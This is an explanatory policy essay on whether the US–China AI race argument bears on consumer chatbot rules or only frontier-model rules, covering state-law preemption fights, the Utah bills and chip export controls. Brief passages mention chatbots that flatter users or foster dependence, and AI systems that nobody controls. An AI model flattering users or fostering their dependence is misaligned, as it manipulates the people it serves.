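# Does the AI race with China bear on consumer chatbot features, or only on frontier capability?

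## The race argument and the two kinds of AI rule

The race argument is the claim that a country should drop or weaken a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) because the rule would help a rival state overtake it. In the American version, the rival is China. People use the argument against rules that have little in common. One law might forbid companies to let their chatbots play the romantic partner of a 14-year-old, while another might make a company wait three months before training its next, most powerful model. Newspapers would call both AI regulation. The three-month wait clearly affects the technology that the two states compete over. The chatbot law's connection to that competition is hard to see, and anyone who believes there is one has to explain it.

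### From a model to a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product with a model inside it. The model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn the text a person types into a reply. To set the parameters, a company runs a program that repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous library of writing and corrects the parameters slightly after each guess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that growing amounts of data and computing power have steadily produced better systems for a decade or more. Computing power, or compute, comes from expensive specialised chips, so this work takes a great deal of money. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given moment, and frontier capability is what they can do, for example in coding, science, cyber operations and AI research.

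After this stage, a model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Companies therefore train it further on judgements about which answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) credits it with making ChatGPT possible. Much of a chatbot's character comes from this training, including how warm it sounds, how readily it flatters and what it refuses to do.

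Everything else the customer encounters is built around the finished model. Hidden instructions at the start of each conversation give the chatbot a name and a persona. Separate software stores notes about the user and adds them to later conversations, a feature companies call memory. Filters scan messages and block some of them. The company also decides whether the app sends notifications, carries advertising, allows romantic conversations or checks users' ages. A company can change most of these consumer features without altering the model's parameters. A companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship, can run on the same model a bank uses to write software, with different instructions.

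So a company could obey the law about the 14-year-old by estimating users' ages, rewriting some instructions and adding a filter. But flattery and emotional warmth come partly from the feedback training, so a law against features that foster dependence might require engineers to redo some of that training. Even then, adjusting an existing model is much less work than training its successor.

A product rule is a law on how an AI service treats its users. A frontier rule is a law on the training, testing, security or release of the most capable models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was a proposed frontier rule that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

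The race argument has never been limited to frontier rules, though. In 2018, as Transformer also recounts, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. By 2023 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, had found the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy. OpenAI has used it against limits on the use of copyrighted material, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Copyright rules affect frontier models more directly than privacy rules or age limits do, because they govern the text the models train on.

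### Two races

The word "race" refers to two contests that are often confused. The geopolitical race is between states, chiefly the United States and China, for military, economic and political advantage from AI. The commercial race is between companies, whatever country they are in, for users, revenue and investment. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likewise distinguishes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

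Competition between companies and competition between countries both create race pressure, the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival might get ahead. But a loss in one need not be a loss in the other. If a rule drives a million teenagers from OpenAI's chatbot to Google's, OpenAI loses ground commercially, but the United States loses nothing to China. An executive can therefore be right that a rule hurts the company's competitive position even if the rule has no effect on national strength.

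### What has to be true

Spelled out, the race argument against any particular rule is a chain:

1. The rule costs a company money, time or users.
2. That loss slows the company's work on frontier models.
3. The slowdown shrinks the lead of the whole country.
4. The smaller lead does strategic harm, and more of it than the harm the rule prevents.

Every link has to hold, and the size of the effect matters as much as its existence. In a hypothetical case, a product rule costs a company 1% of its revenue, and the company cuts its spending on frontier work by the same 1%. If 1% less money means 1% less speed, work that would have taken a year takes about four days longer. That assumption is generous to the race argument, because investors could cover the gap and a company under pressure would presumably cut its least promising experiments first. The rule that makes a company wait three months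 before training imposes a delay directly, although the company's researchers can use the three months for other things.

Some people hold a view on which even four days could matter. Amadori and colleagues call it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI will eventually do most AI research. Each improvement will then speed up the next, so the leader will keep pulling further ahead and even a small initial lead will become impossible to close. The leader could use that advantage to build weapons that neutralise a rival's defences. If this is right, the strategic harm in the last link is so great that a tiny chance of causing it might outweigh a good deal of protection for teenagers. This is the best defence of the race argument, and it is not fanciful. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun, given how much AI agents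 now contribute to AI engineering.

There are two objections to resting a case about chatbots on the idea that the first country to build self-improving AI will keep its lead. First, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that self-improving AI gives a durable lead only if the growth is exponential. They expect diminishing returns instead, because chips, industrial capacity and electricity limit growth, and they expect a rival to catch up once its own systems also begin improving themselves. Second, if the winner is whoever crosses a threshold first, a four-day delay changes the winner only when the two countries would otherwise have arrived within four days of each other, so a rule on romantic personas would decide the race only if it were extremely close.

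The dominant view in American politics is that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), distinguish this from the more ambitious wish to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A general advantage comes in degrees, and losing a little of it does little harm, so the last link in the race argument becomes an ordinary weighing of costs against benefits. Arbel and Tokson likewise think an American lead is worth having but does not exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, cars and power plants.

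### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has made the most systematic critique of this reasoning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a state should give up safety oversight now, win the race, and fix the problems afterwards. The title adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. He argues that each state removes its own safeguards for fear of the other, which leaves both exposed to harm from the technology. He rejects all three premises that he says the belief depends on.

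One premise is what Abiri calls low drag, a slightly confusing name for the belief that rules slow development enough that removing them would make it significantly faster. This premise supports the steps in the chain from a rule to a cost and from the cost to slower frontier work. Abiri answers it mostly with examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, and the average time to authorisation fell by 40%. California's clean-car rules helped create the market for electric cars. He concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised costs across the sector by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

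That is decent evidence that regulation need not slow an industry down, but weak evidence about any given AI rule, since a supervised trial for a payments app has little in common with an age check on a companion chatbot. The nearest AI case in his article partly supports his opponents. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their paperwork. The Baidu case shows that requiring official approval can delay a product's launch, but not whether it delayed the training of Baidu's next model.

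The race argument also assumes that a national lead in AI would last if the work were not slowed. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for that. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, training gets cheaper, and companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Arbel and Tokson add that news of a success can itself help rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, but did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those depend more on factories and tacit skill than on ideas.

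Abiri is right that if the American lead is only a matter of months, deregulation cannot turn it into permanent dominance. But a rule that delayed American developers by the same number of months would erase the lead. His argument is therefore stronger against people who hope to win for good than against an official who only wants to be ahead next year. For that official, the main consideration is how many days or months of delay a particular rule would cause.

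The last premise, net security benefit, supports the final link. It holds that getting to the frontier first makes a country safer on balance, even with few safeguards. Abiri is most forceful against this premise, arguing that unregulated racing spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons and may end in systems that nobody controls. This is a strong reply for frontier rules, because they exist largely to prevent security disasters. Even if such a rule reduced security by slowing the country slightly, it might still leave the country more secure overall.

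The reply does not apply to chatbots. A rule against apps flirting with 14-year-olds does not keep anyone from getting a biological weapon. It protects children, which is a different sort of good from national advantage, and a government has to weigh the two against each other. So people who defend a product rule against the race argument cannot use Abiri's best point. They have to rely mainly on the earlier links, by arguing that the rule does little or nothing to hinder frontier work.

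### Whose race is it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes the premise of the race argument. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that became a book chapter in 2026, he argues that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In passages quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he finds that the strong form of the story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it through investment or lighter regulation. He sees the race that does exist, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, as mainly one among American companies.

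Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in *The Wire China* that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near. The country's leaders, they add, have not made AGI a national target, and nothing suggests a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government's AI+ Initiative aims at diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy rather than its invention. Transformer reports much the same, but its article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so it should not count as independent evidence. The motives of people who promote the race story, however obvious, do not settle whether it is true.

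Two countries can also be in a real contest when one of them describes it differently. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in AI's core areas, and in a 2025 speech that Abiri cites he called AI "a strategic technology". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Transformer quotes, sees Chinese developers racing too, but on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise describes two countries racing towards different ends. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept that rivalry in AI is inevitable for now. Rendall and colleagues warn that China's attitude could change, and that it may feel compelled to race for superintelligence if the American story takes hold.

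The objection therefore seriously weakens the version of the race argument with a finish line and a single prize, but not the version about a broader rivalry over national strength. The Asia Society, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, contends that as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes from whoever builds the best one to whoever puts AI to work across the economy. If so, a rule that made people use AI less could in principle weaken a country without slowing any frontier model. It is hard to see how restricting the 14-year-old's chatbot romance would do this, since the romance adds nothing to economic output, but a broad rule that drove adults away from general-purpose assistants more plausibly could.

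There are four main paths by which a chatbot rule might reach national strength, and each needs evidence of its own:

- *Revenue.* Users leave or pay less, and the company has less money for frontier research.
- *Data and compute.* The company loses conversations from which it could have improved its models. It also frees the chips that were serving those conversations, so this path could lead to a gain.
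- *Compliance.* Age checks, filters, audits and lawsuits take money and the time of engineers who might otherwise have worked on models.
- *Users abroad.* People in other countries turn to Chinese chatbots, and the data and influence go with them. An American rule protects users in America, so this path opens only if companies change their products everywhere or grow too weak at home to compete overseas.

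## The argument in the fight over American state laws

Congress has passed very little legislation on AI, so most American rules on it come from the states. The race argument has therefore come up mainly in a dispute over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal measure on the same subject. Since spring 2025, supporters have tried to preempt state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order, and have drafted several federal statutes. They have talked a great deal about China but very little about chatbots. Whether their measures would have overridden chatbot rules has usually depended on how broadly they were worded and what they exempted.

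### One rulebook or fifty

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the best case for preemption when he testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He was worried about the number of laws, as legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months that year. He asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who wants to build an application and faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions, compliance requirements, bureaucratic hurdles, and liability threats". He said that this, together with European regulation, would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China". He wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI rules, much as it had acted in 1998 to stop states from singling out online commerce for special taxes. He could also cite Democrats who shared his worry, such as Colorado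 governor Jared Polis, who had signed a major AI law and then asked Congress to override it.

Showing that an age limit on companion chatbots costs little does not refute this argument, because fifty cheap rules might still be expensive together. How expensive depends on whether they conflict. Suppose one state requires a chatbot to remind children every hour that it is not human, and another requires a reminder every three hours. A company can meet both rules by using the hourly reminder everywhere. But if one state requires companies to keep proof of each user's age and another forbids them to keep it, they need two versions of the product. Thierer's count of bills does not separate compatible rules from conflicting ones, and many bills never become law.

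The student in a garage, his example, is not training a frontier model, and the companies that do train them can afford lawyers. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with European rules far more onerous than any state's. That argument is convincing for Google but less so for a start-up with four employees. Differing state laws mostly threaten small companies that build products on other companies' models. If the laws held those companies back, the country would lose some diffusion of AI, but it is hard to see how it would lose much frontier capability. The obvious solution to fifty different state rules is a single national one, which Congress could make as strict about chatbots as it liked.

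Thierer did not mention chatbots. He said that under his moratorium states could still pass "technology-neutral" rules, and that existing law on defective products and deceptive practices would deal with many harms. A law written specifically for companion chatbots is not technology-neutral, so his proposal would have blocked it without anyone having to argue that the law helped China.

### The ten-year moratorium

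The House passed such a moratorium on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, as part of a large budget bill, according to the privacy association IAPP. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that language this broad could block a wide range of state laws without any federal replacement. The moratorium would probably have blocked a civil ban on romantic chatbots for minors. The House exempted laws with criminal penalties, so a state could perhaps have kept such a ban by making violations a crime.

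In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a version tied to federal funding. The committee's Republican majority said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that it would help America "beat China in the AI race" and would not affect "tech-neutral laws", including those on children's online safety. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if America lost the race, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position for the next generation".

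Some of the resistance came from Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee who had worked on children's online safety, wanted the provision removed. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on "child online safety". Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute welcomed it in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, but said the new language only clarified what was already true, since the moratorium had never covered generally applicable laws. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee also doubted that the exemption changed much, because they thought it was so vague that companies would challenge nearly every child-safety law in court as "overly burdensome".

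Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to the IAPP. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that America should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations" in its race with China. Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", according to PBS. But when he defended the compromise on children, he said "The agreement protected kids" and did not say that competition with China made protecting them too expensive.

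### Beating China with chatbot rules

House Republicans soon tried again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but that also failed after what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls broad pushback from both parties. Some of the sharpest criticism of preemption came from social conservatives, who accepted that America was racing China and argued that child protection would help it win.

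In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Autumn Dorsey (2025), a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, argues that the country whose people use AI will win the race, and that Americans will not use what they do not trust. "China can compel adoption; America must persuade," she writes. She cites a survey in which 83% of people in China regarded AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, and another in which 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more readily if laws governed its use. Among the harms that states are addressing, she names chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors. She wants Congress to pass federal standards first and then preempt conflicting state laws.

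The mechanism is plausible, and if diffusion matters as much as she thinks, it could make a chatbot rule a small national advantage. Her evidence for it is weaker. People's answers to a poll about a hypothetical law are a poor guide to what they will do, and compulsion would not explain why so many people in China say they like AI. A business deciding whether to buy a coding assistant presumably cares more about whether it works than about what a different chatbot says to teenagers.

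*AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, an Institute for Family Studies paper by Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner, is entirely about chatbots. It supports the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would keep AI companions away from minors. Littlejohn and Hiner argue that, in the long run, children who grow up dependent on companions will be less attentive and worse at thinking, and that a nation of such adults cannot lead anyone. In the short run, they object to a market that pays scarce top AI researchers to make a chatbot sound more like the wrestler John Cena. They say that closing off that business would allow the effort to go into industrial, military and scientific AI.

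According to the talent argument, making money from companions distracts from frontier work, whereas the usual race argument is that the revenue helps pay for it. The talent argument would be stronger if companion products took up much of the top researchers' time, but adapting an existing model requires few of them. As for the argument about children, even if companions do the damage that Littlejohn and Hiner fear, it would take a decade or two to show up in national strength, and most people who talk about the AI race have a shorter period in mind.

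Sanders and Schneier attribute the push for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". They say that AI companies and their investors have promoted the China story for years and are "increasingly backing it with exorbitant lobbying dollars", partly in the hope of bailouts and energy subsidies. They give no figures. Their account would still explain why the moratorium covered almost every kind of AI rule when its backers defended it as a way to win a technological race, since a company that dislikes regulation in general has good reason to ask for broad wording.

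### The executive order and its exception

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and states, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order never names China. It makes three objections to state laws: that fifty regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some laws push ideological bias into models; and that some reach beyond the state's borders. Its only example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

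Many people understood the order to exempt child safety. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had made clear that the government would not use its new powers against child-safety laws. But the order's exception is narrower and covers only the recommendation to Congress that Section 8 tells two officials to draft. That draft must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "child safety protections".

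The parts of the order that take effect without Congress contain no such exception. Section 3 creates a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Section 4 has the Commerce Department list the "onerous" ones, and Section 5 makes states on that list ineligible for certain broadband funds. The order does say that a future national framework should protect children, and officials could choose to leave chatbot laws alone, but these three sections don't require them to do so. The Commerce list must also include laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so a company could try that argument against a compulsory "I am not human" notice. Even the draft for Congress doesn't exempt rules that protect adults, such as limits on features that foster dependence.

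### Two bills in Utah

A Utah bill tested the exception within two months. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state's House of Representatives and a former Google employee, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the bill would have made frontier AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans. It would also have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS, a business news site, compares it with New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI developers disclose their risk assessments. HB 286 was therefore mostly a frontier rule, with some child protection in it.

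A House committee approved the bill unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote in a one-sentence memo to Utah's legislators, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo gave no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when a reporter from KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, asked him to. The bill then stalled.

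Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, reports no White House objection to Fiefia's other bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act. The bill would make chatbots remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a human, and offer crisis resources to users who express suicidal thoughts. It would also ban sexual content and the promotion of suicide in conversations with minors. The House passed it and sent it to the Senate while HB 286 sat on the House floor. Mike Schultz, the Speaker, said the House would "for sure" move the chatbot bill forward. He was more sympathetic to Washington about HB 286, and said he could understand concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security".

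According to Cabrera, Republican leaders in Utah would not accept laws on the development of AI because such laws might send companies abroad to find laxer rules. Fiefia replied that his bill did not regulate development. He said its only requirement was "Tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe."

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the dispute. The two bills had the same sponsor, legislature and month, and the White House opposed the one about frontier companies. That suggests it did not see ordinary chatbot protections as a threat to the national lead, although we can only guess at its reasoning from a one-sentence memo. Requiring child-protection plans did not save HB 286 either, a tension that the law firm Mintz (2026) noted at the time. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), an unnamed White House official says the administration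 has never told a state it cannot enact child-safety protections. That is consistent with the memo only if a bill requiring child-protection plans does not count as a child-safety protection.

### What the White House asked Congress for

The recommendation the order had called for appeared in March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends that Congress impose product rules of its own. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and add features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and parents would get controls over screen time and content. The administration wants to keep compliance costs low. Age checks should be "commercially reasonable" and might require only a parent's word, and Congress should avoid "open-ended liability". Still, the administration would be unlikely to propose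 national chatbot rules for minors if it believed they would make the United States lose the race.

The framework connects national security to a different kind of law, state regulation of AI development. It says states should not regulate development because it has "key foreign policy and national security implications". This is close to the distinction between frontier rules and product rules.

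The March framework still leaves state chatbot laws open to preemption. The December order had promised not to seek preemption of state laws on child safety, but the framework promises to spare "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A statute about companion chatbots applies to one technology, so it might not qualify. Another passage makes this less clear by preserving the states' power to enforce laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". Laws that protect adults are more exposed, because the framework says states should not "unduly burden Americans’ use of AI" for anything that would be lawful without AI. Since flirting and relying too much on a friend are both lawful, a company could quote that sentence against almost any limit on companion chatbots for adults.

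### Drafts and bargains in Congress

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models. Obernolte said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the world in AI". According to a document from Trahan's office, it would displace a Californian requirement to publish summaries of training data, among other laws. The draft would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

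This exempts most chatbot rules, such as age checks, limits on notifications and bans on romantic personas, because they concern how a company offers a finished model. A law against flattery or features that foster dependence is a harder case, because complying might mean changing how the model is trained on feedback, and a lawyer could call that development. AI safety groups also expected the ban to apply more broadly in practice than its wording suggested. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complained that existing state laws did "far more for Americans on issues like child safety" than the draft would.

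Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked version in July, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. It covers the most advanced models, and its sponsors narrowed its preemption of state laws. According to Capitol Releases, this change helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in House committees.

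Meanwhile, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the White House was negotiating with senators over a package to block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorised digital copies of people. Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium a year earlier, was leading the work on the text. This trade would be rational even for someone who thought online-safety rules slowed American companies a little, provided that state laws slowed them more, but it would be very strange for someone who thought such rules would hand the lead to China.

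Later that month, House Republicans made concessions on preemption in their own children's safety package, which covers chatbots as well as social media (Whitford, 2026, *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’*). The two main federal chatbot bills, the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, both won unanimous committee votes.

Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate, was negotiating a frontier bill himself by September, fifteen months after warning about the Chinese communists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on Cruz's talks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe.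 It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so it was unclear how the bill would treat state chatbot laws. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation.

### December 2026

None of this has produced a federal law that preempts the states. Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The November elections then gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two co-authors (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard could now follow. Whoever drafts one could still use the patchwork argument. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision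 Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* again argues for a single national rule by citing an "AI Cold War" with China.

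## Chips, frontier models and the size of the American lead

House Republicans tried and failed in 2025 to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill. In December 2026 a new defence bill is about to carry a ban on selling China the best American AI chips. The ban is an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad. Export controls are better evidence than speeches of what a government considers strategic, because they are expensive. Forbidding one of the country's most valuable companies to sell to a huge market means giving up billions of dollars, and officials presumably do that only for things they think matter.

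The absence of export controls on chatbot personas doesn't prove that personas have no strategic value. A control makes sense only for something the rival lacks and cannot easily copy, and Chinese engineers don't need an American licence to write a flirtatious persona. But the existing controls do show where officials think they can hold a rival back, and in AI that is almost entirely compute.

### How a ban on machines slows a model

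The controls begin with chipmaking equipment, several steps removed from any chatbot. Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and the Dutch government, at Washington's urging, has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which can still print fine patterns by going over the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

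Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, therefore gets fewer and weaker chips than it wants. Comparisons usually use Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as the unit. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300, from its newer Blackwell generation, are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

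Huawei makes weaker chips than Nvidia and fewer of them, and these gaps multiply because total compute is the power of each chip times the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve considerably by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls restrict what it most needs in order to grow.

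Cottier and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the computing power of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China. They found the cooling units on its buildings in satellite photographs and used the heat those units could remove to work out how much power the chips inside could draw. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the chips now running there have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

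A developer with less compute trains smaller models, or trains them for less time, and runs fewer experiments. It can also serve fewer customers, because the same chips can be used to train a model and to run it for users. The controls therefore affect Chinese chatbots indirectly, by making chips scarce, and that shortage affects coding assistants as much as companion chatbots.

### What the controls cover

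In early December 2026 the main controls look like this:

| | Controlled | Largely uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The most advanced printing machines, and many other tools for making advanced chips | Most tools for making older kinds of chip |
| Chips | Blackwell-class chips; the older H200, which Washington allows into China case by case | Chips below the performance limits, such as those in ordinary laptops |
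| Compute | Advanced chips physically sent to China | Time on the same chips, rented in a data centre elsewhere |
| Models | Nothing at present; two Anthropic models for 18 days in June | Open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Consumer features | Nothing | Personas, memory, romance, notifications, advertising, age limits |

Renting foreign chips through the cloud is a large gap in US sanctions. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese users will get the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign cloud services in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which works out to about 690,000 H100s. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies get more compute from rented foreign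 chips than from all of those 910Cs.

No American export control covers a consumer feature. Bans on Chinese apps come closer to doing so, but they keep foreign products out of America and are based on worries about data and influence.

### The argument over Nvidia's sales

The United States first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, and since then the dispute has mostly been over how powerful a chip Nvidia may sell there. Nvidia designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the administration had reversed itself and agreed to license the sales if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% share.

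Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling chips to China. He told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had failed. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, he said, and Chinese chip makers had gained customers and a reason to improve. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion. On this view, selling Nvidia chips to China keeps its developers writing software for American hardware and denies Huawei those sales. In July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

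Opponents of chip sales to China think compute is what China lacks most, so selling it makes no sense. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, though that is no reason to think he is wrong. Fedasiuk (2026) is less dramatic in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He wants America to export its compute widely, "just not to China".

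Huang's argument depends on Nvidia's chips replacing Huawei's. That would happen if Huawei could make many more chips and lacked only buyers. Somala and Bye's work suggests that manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's output, so losing customers to Nvidia would not reduce the number of chips it makes. Most of what Nvidia sold to China in the next few years would therefore probably add to Chinese compute. The H200 has the same raw speed as the H100, so 81,000 of them would add as much compute as Horinger has, as would only about 32,000 Blackwell chips. Huang may have a better case in the longer term, because Huawei can use its profits and its customers' experience to improve its chips and software.

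Like opponents of chatbot rules, he appeals to the race with China, arguing that a restriction costs an American company revenue and benefits a Chinese competitor. Many of the politicians most worried about China have rejected this argument. They are willing to reduce Nvidia's revenue because they think the chips matter more to the national lead than the company's income does. Even China hawks, then, don't assume that a loss to an American company is a loss to America. This doesn't show that revenue never matters, and the comparison with chatbot companies is limited because Nvidia sells chips and leaves the leading frontier models to others.

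In July 2026, lawmakers put three export-control measures on chips into the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act deals with chip sales, the Chip Security Act is meant to stop exported chips from being diverted, and the MATCH Act is meant to bring allies such as the Netherlands into line on chip-making machines. Chow (2026) reports the Chinese government's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

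Nvidia and its competitor AMD spent September lobbying the White House to remove or weaken the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profit could override national security.

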